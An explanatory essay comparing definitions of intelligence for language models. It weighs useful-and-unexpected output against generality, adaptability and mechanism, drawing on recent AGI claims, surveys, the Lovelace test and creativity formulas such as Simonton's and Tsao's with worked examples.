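# Defining intelligence for language models: useful and unexpected output compared with generality, adaptability and mechanism

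## Why the definition matters, and the four main candidates

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and to carry out tasks as an agent using software tools. People disagree about whether such systems are intelligent, and much of the disagreement is about what "intelligent" means. Two people who define the word differently can watch the same model do the same things and reach opposite conclusions.

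OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Brockman said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He presented this as a personal belief, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) tied his statement directly to Astra's release. The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference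 and journal, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Brockman more or less conceded the point. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a briefing report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. Huang has a stake in the matter too. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) notes that this was his second such announcement of the year, and that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The claim could still be true, but nobody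 can check it because neither man said what would count against it.

The definition has also mattered financially, because OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once gave a declaration of AGI contractual consequences. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that such a threshold can reward a company for postponing the declaration, or for staying vague about what its systems can do, even when the technology hasn't changed. They also note that the choice of definition affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off.

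### Definition, test and measure

Arguments about machine intelligence often confuse a definition, a test and a measure. A definition fixes what a word means, a test is a procedure that yields evidence about whether the definition applies, and a measure is the number the test produces. For example, a competent driver can be defined as someone who can handle ordinary traffic safely. The test is a half-hour drive with an examiner, and the measure is the number of faults recorded. A learner who would be dangerous on a wet motorway can still pass, and a good driver can fail because of nerves. Because the definition is separate from the test, we can use it to criticise the test in such cases.

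An evaluator who has only a definition of intelligence can form an opinion about whether a model meets it, but can't settle the question. Fletcher and Khan, for example, quote Google DeepMind's definition of AGI: AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A tester still has to decide which tasks to include and whether "humans" means the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. Two honest testers who decide differently could report opposite results.

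Defining intelligence by a test creates a different problem. Alan Turing's 1950 paper set aside the question of what intelligence is and proposed testing whether a person in conversation can tell the machine from a human. Brockman, in the Stratechery interview, admires this as a smart way to sidestep the question. It was, but it leaves no way to say that a machine passed for the wrong reasons. The psychologist Edwin Boring had taken a more extreme version of this position in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, which implies that no intelligence test can be badly made.

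Most of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Testers usually run the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, and the harness can affect the result as much as the model does. For example, ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, so it has to infer the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society. Which score to use depends on whether one is judging the model in a setup that treats every company's system alike or the model with the software its maker intends for it, and that choice can't be made from the scores. ARC Prize warns against reading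 a near-perfect result as proof of AGI.

Benchmark scores can also be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A high score is then no longer evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. How much this matters also depends on the definition of intelligence. Someone who only wants correct answers may not care where they came from, but contamination invalidates the test for someone who defines intelligence as the ability to handle new problems.

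### What researchers have meant by the word

Psychologists were collecting rival definitions of intelligence long before language models existed. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), probably the largest such collection, lists about 70 from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter, who are AI researchers themselves, found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, for which they had also worked out a formula.

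Legg and Hutter say the similarities among the many definitions persuaded them that a single general one was possible, but several entries on their list fit it less well. Howard Gardner, the psychologist known for the theory of multiple intelligences, includes the ability to create products that a culture values, which makes intelligence depend partly on an audience's judgment. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum describe it as quickly finding a solution in what looks to observers like an immense space of possibilities, so their definition depends partly on what observers expect. The psychologist J. Peterson calls intelligence a biological mechanism, which would rule out every computer.

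Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They started from the same collection, which they reduced to two themes, an agent in an environment and adaptation to novel situations. They drew up a list of criteria from the collection and later literature, then sent out a questionnaire through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025. They received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics. The best-represented fields were language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence" and, separately, those they thought current language models lacked.

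| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

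Respondents most often ticked generalization and adaptability together, which is unsurprising given the wording. The questionnaire described generalization as handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. Neither is quite the same as range, the number of different things a system can already do. Reasoning was just as popular but only weakly linked to the other two, so respondents seem to have treated it separately. The survey barely covered useful surprise. The original form included creativity but gave no working definition, and Højer and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. The survey cannot show that researchers reject the idea that intelligence lies in useful and unexpected output, because they were not asked about it.

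Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. When respondents marked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Respondents had in mind models from January 2025 or earlier, so the 29% is weak evidence of how the same people would answer after Astra. The choice of criteria is probably less outdated, since it did not depend on any particular model.

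Students, postdocs and senior researchers chose much the same criteria, yet about 56% of the students called current models intelligent, while about 77% of the senior researchers said they were not. The two groups may have read the evidence differently, or a word like "reasoning" may have meant different things to different people, a possibility that Højer and colleagues raise. Either explanation would fit their finding that 62% of respondents thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Tests of generalization had the most support of the options offered, at 37%.

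The respondents were volunteers, and disproportionately Western and academic. Another 86 people began the questionnaire but did not finish, many stopping just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers who care about the topic find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence.

### Four candidates and one colleague

When people call a language model intelligent, or refuse to, they usually have one or more of four criteria in mind. Under the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, a system is intelligent to the degree that it produces output its users find useful and did not expect. Under generality, it is intelligent to the degree that it can do many different kinds of task well. Under adaptability, it is intelligent to the degree that it can become good at tasks it was not prepared for, quickly and with few resources. Under the mechanism criterion,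 intelligence depends on how a system produces its output, so the output alone is not enough to show whether the system is intelligent.

Experts already disagree along these lines. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed several of them after Astra's release. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn better, without first needing to take in the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The three could agree on every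 fact about what Astra does and still disagree about its intelligence, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of tasks it can take on, Bach how much it must read to learn, and Goertzel its originality.

Suppose a company's billing system crashes at the end of every month, and for a year nobody has found out why. A colleague suggests moving one overnight job to an earlier hour, which no one else had thought of, and the crashes stop. By the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, she showed intelligence, at least on this occasion, because her suggestion was unexpected and it worked.

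Someone who cares about generality would want to know what else she can do, since one repair is little evidence of how well she manages budgets or handles an angry customer. Judging her adaptability requires knowing her history. The fix is impressive if she had never seen the system before Monday, but roughly what we would expect if she had spent ten years maintaining an identical one elsewhere. Someone who cares about mechanism would ask how she found the fix. She may have traced the crash through the logs and worked out that two jobs were competing for the same file, or she may have remembered a forum post describing the same fault.

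Suppose she got the suggestion from the forum post, has those ten years behind her, and is hopeless at everything else in the office. She then meets the standard of useful surprise but does badly on the other three. Her deskmate might be the reverse, able to pick up any new task in an afternoon, do it soundly and explain every step, but never surprising anybody. The conflict is seldom this sharp in people, because the four qualities tend to occur together, so a clever suggestion is decent evidence of the rest. It is weaker evidence in a language model, which has read vastly more than any colleague and often does very well on some tasks while failing others that people find similar or easier.

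Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition of intelligence is objectively the correct one, though they think some are more concise, precise and general than others. A definition should still match ordinary use at least roughly. Nearly everyone in the 2025 survey called humans intelligent, so a definition that excluded most people would describe something other than intelligence. So would one that included a pocket calculator because it does long division better than anyone.

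An observer also has to be able to apply the definition, and each candidate makes this difficult in a different way. Judging novelty requires knowing what users expected beforehand, which people rarely write down. Judging generality requires a defensible sample of tasks. Judging adaptability requires knowing what the system had already seen, and a model's developer may not publish its training data. The mechanism criterion is probably the hardest to apply, because it requires looking inside the model and having some agreement on what a good process would look like.

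Finally, a definition should draw the distinctions that matter for a decision. A laboratory searching for new drug candidates wants ideas its chemists would not have had, and can tolerate many poor ones if they are cheap to test. A firm processing invoices does not want unexpected output. If both ask for "the most intelligent model" and get the same ranking, at least one may well buy the wrong system.

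## The case for useful and unexpected output

The idea that intelligence is the ability to produce useful and unexpected output has no founding text. Its defenders have to piece it together from a Victorian note on a calculating machine, a radio talk, a proposed test for creative software and some blog posts about chess. Most of these writers were arguing about something slightly different. For language models, *Turing Test 2.0* (Mappouras, 2025) comes closest to stating the idea outright. It defines general intelligence as the ability to generate new information that lets a system do something it could not do before. Under this definition, the information has to be new to the system, whether or not its users expected it.

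Although the idea has scattered origins, many researchers seem sympathetic to it. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 56% of respondents selected creativity as relevant to intelligence, about as many as selected goal achievement, and 50% thought current models lacked it. Respondents each used their own definition of creativity, so these figures are only a rough sign that many researchers connect intelligence with some kind of originality.

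### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later readers took her to mean that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. If that claim about machines is true, and if intelligence requires originating things, then no computer is intelligent.

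In his 1950 paper, Alan Turing restated the objection as the claim that computers can never take us by surprise. He replied that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated in a hurry and expected the wrong result. He also asked whether people ever do anything "really new". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* develops this point, arguing that a program limits what a computer can do, but biology and genetic inheritance also limit people, perhaps in much the same way.

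Turing's BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, gave a more careful answer. He granted that Lovelace had accurately described how people used computers at the time. Mathematicians planned the whole calculation in advance and preferred to have as little doubt as possible about what would happen. But he thought people could use the machines differently. Barring mechanical faults, a computer does only what its programmer orders, but the programmer need not know what those orders will lead to, just as someone planting a seed need not understand germination. If a program resulted in the machine "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated", Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than give the programmer all the credit.

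Turing already had both halves of the criterion, though he said "interesting" where a modern defender would say "useful". He also saw that unpredictability is easy to produce. A roulette wheel or a supply of radium could make a machine's behaviour random, but he said that this would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think. He had in mind the surprise a teacher enjoys when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught.

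In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, Delacroix (2021) points out that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and thinks Turing lost her point when he restated her objection in terms of it. An attentive mother can't anticipate what her toddler will do next, and someone who follows instructions to the letter may astonish an audience, but neither the toddler nor the performer is original for that reason. An unrecognised artist may also break with accepted norms without surprising anyone. Delacroix separates trivial surprises, which arise because people can store and process only so much information, from surprises that make people question their understanding of themselves or the world. Turing's surprise at his corrected sums was trivial in this sense.

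She seems right about the word "originate", but a defender of the criterion can drop that word and claim only that intelligence consists of useful surprise. The toddler is then no problem, because the behaviour is unexpected but not very useful. The artist is a harder case, because the work is novel relative to the field's whole history, but nobody had an expectation for it to upset. The criterion therefore gives the work no credit until somebody pays attention to it, although the artist's abilities presumably don't change at that point.

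### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a stricter standard than surprise. They thought the Turing test encouraged trickery, because people who build programs to pass it know perfectly well that they have merely fooled the judges. Their alternative depends on what the builder knows. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets it out, an artificial agent *a* with a designer *h* passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

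1. *a* outputs something, *o*.
2. *a* produces *o* through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. *h*, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

The third condition, that the programmer cannot explain the result even in hindsight, is the most demanding. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks grants that computer programs often give results that nobody anticipated, including him. But a program still fails the test if its programmer is surprised by an output, spends a week tracing it and finds that it follows from a rule she wrote.

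According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers do unintended things because programmers are careless or not clever enough, or because hardware breaks, and that none of this amounts to originating anything. The encyclopedia responds that people originate something in nearly every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the circumstances, and that a computer might be able to do the same. Language models now do this constantly, so they originate things by that modest standard. But the standard is probably too modest to persuade anyone who agreed with Bringsjord.

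Riedl reports a different complaint, that no machine could ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. For a learning system, they could work out what data would have produced that output. Whether this rules out language models depends on what counts as an explanation. Their developers wrote the training procedure and have every number in the network, so they can trace the arithmetic behind an answer, but they usually can't say in terms a person could follow why the model gave that answer and not another. No language model passes if tracing the arithmetic is enough, whereas requiring an intelligible explanation lets a great many outputs pass, including wrong dates and invented citations.

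Neither reading separates good answers from bad ones, because none of the three conditions concerns an answer's value. It is also strange for intelligence to depend on the designers' ignorance. If researchers learned how to explain a model's answers, the model would no longer meet the definition, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The second condition is still worth keeping, because a system that produces one brilliant answer through a fault it can't repeat has not shown much intelligence.

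### From creativity to intelligence

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote *The Creative Mind*, introduced the requirement of value. In Riedl's summary, she proposed that a creative system should be able to produce things that are new, surprising and valuable. She described surprise as realising that something one believed highly improbable has happened. Novelty and surprise are separate requirements. A compound that another laboratory made in 1970 can surprise a chemist who has never heard of it, and a fresh string of random digits is almost certainly new but surprises nobody.

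These terms are close to the criterion of usefulness and novelty, but Boden was describing creativity. An accountant who never makes a mistake but has no original ideas does not seem unintelligent, so extending the terms from creativity to intelligence needs an argument.

Riedl believes that some creative tasks require human-level intelligence, so any system that can do them must have it. In his version of the Lovelace Test, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee can veto demands that are unrealistic for an average person, and nobody judges the result's beauty, so amateur work is good enough. Riedl's sample task is to write a love story involving an alien abduction, in which the girl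 saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

The test also yields a score. Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another each round until the agent fails. If *H* is the set of evaluators, and the agent first fails evaluator *i* in round *nᵢ*, the score is Σ*nᵢ* / |*H*|, the average round of first failure. For example, if an agent fails three evaluators in rounds 4, 6 and 8, its score is 6. Riedl set no threshold above which an agent counts as intelligent, so the score can only be used to compare agents.

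Riedl argues that writing fiction to order takes commonsense knowledge, planning, a grasp of what other people think and feel, and command of language. In 2014 no story generator could pass his test. Any leading chatbot can now write the talking-cat story in seconds, to a standard most amateurs would accept. Either these systems have the abilities Riedl listed, or a system can write such stories without them. We can't tell which from his argument, because it assumes that the abilities are necessary, and that was a guess in 2014, when nobody had built a system that could write such stories.

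Mappouras reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls information "functional" if a system can use it to do something, and observes that training only passes such information from a teacher to a student. If training were the only way to gain it, the total across all systems could never grow. Human know-how has clearly grown, so some systems must be able to generate functional information. He equates general intelligence with this ability.

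Mappouras's example is Turing's wartime work on Enigma, the German cipher machine. Turing knew how the machine worked and had the intercepted messages, but could not decode them before the Germans changed the settings each day. He then realised that names, dates, weather reports and other stock phrases kept recurring, and that targeting them would make decoding much faster. The phrases had been in the messages all along, and his insight made them usable. To pass the kind of test Mappouras proposes, a system must turn unusable information into usable information with no outside help except being told whether it has passed or failed. It must then solve the task consistently, which rules out a "lucky guess".

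This is a good argument that novelty matters, since without it people could only pass around what they already knew. But it doesn't follow that each intelligent individual has to produce something new. A few inventors would be enough to make total knowledge grow while everyone else learned from them, and it would be odd to call the learners unintelligent. Mappouras also counts a system as "general" if it passes a single suitable test, on any task, which is a low standard for such a broad term.

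### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can't predict his next move. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the risks of AI, asked what it then means to believe that Kasparov is a highly intelligent player. He imagined Kasparov facing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player, the one that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change that guess, but it does lead him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won.

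Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in a drive to the airport. A friend is driving him through a city he doesn't know, and at each junction he has no idea whether they will turn left, turn right or go straight. He is still confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took completely different turns. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. In a companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he calls this combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes a "weird balance".

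A stronger player's moves must be somewhat unpredictable to a weaker one. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So a system that is better than its user at some task must at some point do something the user did not foresee. This is probably the best reason to include unexpectedness in a definition of intelligence.

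Unpredictable output doesn't imply that a system is more competent than a person, however. Arbital adds that a less competent system can also be unpredictable, for instance because it searches among options that people have difficulty handling, and that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Before each of Kasparov's moves, you write down how likely you think he is to play each legal move. You might give 50% to taking the knight, 30% to castling and 20% to advancing a pawn. A machine then plays in Kasparov's place, picking each move at random with those odds. If your guesses are well calibrated, so that Kasparov plays moves you rate at 20% a fifth of the time, the machine will surprise you as much, on average, as he does.

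The machine will also play much worse than Kasparov. When Kasparov advances the pawn, he has usually seen something you missed, but the machine advances it one time in five whether or not the move is good. Over a whole game, it will make blunders you considered possible only because you don't understand chess well enough to rule them out. A stronger player could write down better odds and get a better machine. Someone who could predict Kasparov perfectly would get a machine that played just like him, and would never be surprised by either.

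The amount of surprise alone is therefore not enough to show intelligence. Kasparov's surprising moves are connected to winning, unlike those of the machine that moves at random. Yudkowsky observes that when he plays a superior opponent, a surprising move makes him more confident that he will lose. Against an opponent who moves at random, a surprising move should have the opposite effect, because it is probably a mistake.

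All this supports requiring the same output to be both unexpected and useful. A system that gave sound but obvious answers half the time and surprising nonsense the other half would not qualify, because none of its answers would be both. But Yudkowsky's examples also suggest that the surprise may be a by-product. His belief in Kasparov amounts to a prediction about who wins, so a critic could drop the surprise and define intelligence by useful work alone.

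He also thought "intelligence" was too narrow a word for what he was describing, and preferred "optimization process". Natural selection fits the pattern too, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism, and it has produced many useful things that nobody expected. A defender of the criterion has to either call natural selection intelligent or restrict the definition to systems that people can put questions to. That restriction seems reasonable for judging language models, but the idea of useful surprise doesn't require it.

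### What the criterion offers a user

Suppose a hydrologist asks a model why her flood forecasts run too high every spring. She can say whether the answer had already occurred to her and, once she has tried it, whether it helped. She doesn't need a theory of what a mind is. She also doesn't need a fair sample of tasks, the training data or a view inside the model, the requirements that make the other three definitions hard to apply. This is a considerable advantage for someone choosing a tool.

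She also doesn't need the model to resemble a person. Some critics call the Turing test chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can hold a conversation with us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this charge is beside the point because Turing never claimed that everything intelligent would pass. Anyone who did treat human likeness as essential would have trouble judging current AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect it to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes to mix remarkable insight with errors that few people would make. A user can credit such a system for the insight even if its other behaviour seems alien. She should also count the errors, which are unexpected too and can waste a good deal of her time.

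The criterion also fits the reasons people consult anything. If you could predict everything an adviser would tell you, there would usually be little point in asking. A doctor who confirms a diagnosis you considered 60% likely has still told you something, because she might have disagreed. People do pay for software that does exactly what they expect, but they use it to save labour, not to find anything out.

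Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, has made the related point that reasoning exists to subvert expectations. This is partly right, since nobody would need to think a problem through if doing so always led back to their first guess. But much reasoning is checking. An engineer who recalculates the load on a bridge hopes to get the same number again, and the work is worthwhile because the number might have come out differently. Reasoning therefore has to be capable of overturning an expectation, but it doesn't have to actually overturn one.

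### Search engines, books and calculators

Search engines and good reference books regularly give people useful information they did not expect, but few people would call either intelligent. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) raises the general worry that if any sufficiently complex functional system counts as intelligent, vast databases and elaborate lookup tables could qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish one system from another.

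A defender of this definition can reply that a book's useful surprises show the author's intelligence, not the book's. That seems right about books, but a sceptic can make the same argument about a language model and credit its useful surprises to the millions of people who wrote its training text.

The more promising reply is that the output must be made for the question, not merely retrieved. The page in the book doesn't qualify because it existed before the reader had her problem. Riedl had this in mind when he said his constraints made the test "Google-proof". If an evaluator sets ten constraints and each could have taken any of a hundred values, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and no library holds a ready-made story for more than a tiny fraction of them. An agent that keeps satisfying new combinations can't be retrieving finished stories.

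Most real questions are not like that. A user who asks why her database is slow may get an answer that the model composed for her situation or one that closely follows an old forum post, and she usually can't tell which. To find out, she would need the training data or a way to look inside the model, and one of the criterion's main attractions was that it required neither.

This reply also uses "merely" to dismiss retrieval, which can take intelligence. A doctor who sees a baffling patient and remembers an obscure case report from thirty years ago has retrieved the answer, and most of us would call that intelligent. The intelligence lies in recognising that this report, out of the thousands she has read, fits this patient. If retrieved answers didn't count as intelligent, a lot of human expertise wouldn't count either.

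Yudkowsky's drive to the airport suggests a better way to make the distinction. If the friend stayed at home and gave the visitor a printed list of turns, the list would be useful, and the visitor could not have predicted what was on it. But it would work only from one house, whereas the friend could get to the airport from anywhere in the city. A user can test a language model in the same way, by changing the question so that the old answer becomes wrong. She might add that the database is slow only on Mondays, or that she has already tried the obvious fix. The text of a book would stay the same whatever she added. If the model keeps giving her useful answers that fit each new version, she has good evidence that they depend on her question, whether or not parts of them came from a forum.

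With this addition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it repeatedly produces output its users find useful and did not expect, and that its output remains useful when they vary the question. This seems to be the most defensible version of the position, and users can still apply it without seeing inside the model. But it partly relies on a rival definition, because a system that copes with variations nobody prepared it for shows a form of adaptability.

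Philosophers can still construct a counterexample. Ned Block imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that looks human and works from a table containing a programmed response to every possible input at every stage of its life. It would pass any test that depends on varying the question, since the table also covers the variations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks behaviour is enough to establish intelligence can either deny that Blockhead is logically possible or accept that it is intelligent. The counterexample poses little practical problem for the criterion. Ten constraints with a hundred values each would already require more entries than anyone could write, and a table covering a lifetime of conversation would be incomparably larger. Blockhead does show that output could in principle be useful and surprising without intelligence, which matters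 for a strict definition but much less for choosing between two models.

The pocket calculator is a more troublesome case because it is a real device. It computes the product of 17,389 and 4,231 instead of retrieving a stored answer, and the result changes correctly whenever either number does. A shopkeeper who needs the product finds it useful and could not have predicted the digits. Turing seems to have been surprised by his own machine in much the same way.

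The defender could say that intelligence comes in degrees and that the calculator has very little of it. But the obvious explanation for why it has so little is that it can do only one kind of thing, which is an appeal to generality. Alternatively, the defender could follow Delacroix and dismiss the surprise as trivial, because the shopkeeper knows how to do long multiplication and lacked only the time. The digits are unexpected to a shopkeeper who guesses but not to one who does the multiplication, so whether the calculator counts as intelligent depends on whose expectations we use.

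## Turning the criterion into a formula, and the problem of whose expectations count

The shopkeeper can't predict the digits of 17,389 × 4,231, but before she presses a key she is sure that the calculator will get them right. A formula from the psychology of creativity keeps these two expectations apart. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, derived it from the conditions for a US patent, which require an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. He turned each condition into a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied the three. In the notation of his later article, *Scientific Creativity* (2021), the creativity of an idea is

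*c* = *u*(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)

Here *u* is the idea's utility, or how well it works in the end. The probability *p* is the chance that the idea would have come up anyway, so 1 − *p* measures originality. The value *v* is how far the idea's utility was known beforehand, so 1 − *v* measures surprise. In Simonton's example, a scientist has an idea that was unlikely to occur to her (*p* = 0.2), works fairly well (*u* = 0.8) and began as a hunch (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

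Simonton multiplies the terms because a high score on one quality shouldn't make up for a zero on another. Reinventing the wheel today would be useful but unoriginal, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would be original but useless. Both would score well if he added the terms, but multiplying gives them zero.

The formula also gives the calculator's answer a low score for creativity. The shopkeeper knew that the digits would be right, so *v* is close to 1 and *c* is close to 0. Simonton himself gives the product of two integers as an example of a useful but uncreative answer.

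Kasparov also scores low under Simonton's formula, because even a weak player is confident that Kasparov's next move will be good. Unpredictable moves with predictable success were the best argument for including unexpectedness, but under this formula a move scores well only if its success was also in doubt. A defender of the criterion could drop *v* and keep *u*(1 − *p*), but then the calculator scores well again. Simonton keeps *v* because without it the formula doesn't distinguish a creative idea from one that somebody knew to be good and irrationally ignored.

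Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* defines all three quantities, including *p* and *v*, by the scientist's own experience while working on the problem, whatever the field decides later. He therefore rates Einstein's special relativity as more creative than the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, an earlier explanation of the same experimental result with equivalent equations, because Einstein relied less on the existing expertise of classical physics. It is hard to say what a language model "knew beforehand" about the value of its answer. The usefulness-and-novelty criterion avoids that difficulty by using the user's expectations, but the score then depends on who the user is.

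### Surprise as a change of belief

Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) proposed a version that *Scientific Creativity* describes as far more sophisticated mathematically. They replaced Simonton's two terms for originality and surprise with a single term for learning:

*c* = *u* · *l*

*u* is now the observer's estimate of the idea's utility after trying it, and *l* is how much the trial changed the observer's beliefs about that utility. An idea scores well if it works and the observer had thought it wouldn't, a combination the paper calls "implausible utility".

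They illustrate this with a treasure hidden in one of six bins. Suppose the searchers are fairly sure it is in the blue bin. Finding it there is useful but teaches them little, while finding that bin empty teaches them something but leaves them without the treasure. Finding the red bin empty is neither useful nor informative, because they didn't expect the treasure to be there. Of these four outcomes, only finding the treasure in the red bin is both useful and informative.

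Tsao and his colleagues quantify *l* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible level of utility, they divide the probability the observer gives it after the trial by the probability she gave it before, and take the logarithm of that ratio. They then average these logarithms, weighting each level by its probability after the trial. The divergence is zero if her beliefs haven't changed and large if she now considers likely what she had almost ruled out.

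The bins are a simple case because a search leaves no doubt about where the treasure is. If the searchers gave the blue bin a 90% chance and the red bin 2%, finding the treasure in the blue bin has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1, and finding it in the red bin has one of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. The treasure is worth the same in either bin, so finding it in the red bin scores almost forty times as high.

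Beliefs about an answer's utility are usually less definite than this, so Tsao and his colleagues model them as bell curves (Gaussian distributions), each with a mean and a spread, or standard deviation. If the mean and spread are *m*₀ and *s*₀ before the trial and *m*₁ and *s*₁ after it, then

*l* = ln(*s*₀/*s*₁) − ½ + [*s*₁² + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)²] / (2*s*₀²)

An observer can learn by becoming more certain, which reduces the spread, or by changing her estimate, which moves the mean. The formula squares the change in the mean but counts the reduction in spread mainly through a logarithm, so a large change in her estimate soon outweighs everything else. Tsao and his colleagues welcome this because they think people learn more from a rough experiment that overturns a belief than from a careful one that confirms it.

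### The same answer for an expert and a novice

Suppose a language model suggests a fix for the hydrologist's flood forecasts. She is an expert and expects the fix to have a mean utility of about 0.8, with a spread of 0.1. When she tries it, the mean is 0.9 and the spread is still 0.1. Because the spread hasn't changed, the logarithm is zero, and *l* = −0.5 + (0.01 + 0.01)/0.02 = 0.5. The answer's score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

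A novice in the same office asks the same question, gets the same answer and reaches the same final opinion of it, but he had expected a utility of only 0.2, with a spread of 0.2. For him *l* = 0.69 − 0.5 + (0.01 + 0.49)/0.08, or about 6.4, and the score is about 5.8. The model's answer therefore scores about thirteen times higher for the novice, even though it solves the problem equally well in both cases.

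It also matters how sure the novice was. The last two rows of this table keep his low estimate and change only its spread.

| User | Expected utility | Spread | *l* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Novice who admits he can't tell | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Novice who is certain it won't work | 0.2 | 0.1 | 24.5 | 22 |

The novice who is confidently wrong gives the model a score ten times higher than the one who knows the limits of his knowledge. This is reasonable for a measure of surprise, since people who are certain are more surprised when they turn out to be wrong, but it is perverse for a measure of the model's intelligence. A company could raise its model's score by choosing overconfident beginners as testers, or by telling testers beforehand that the model is hopeless.

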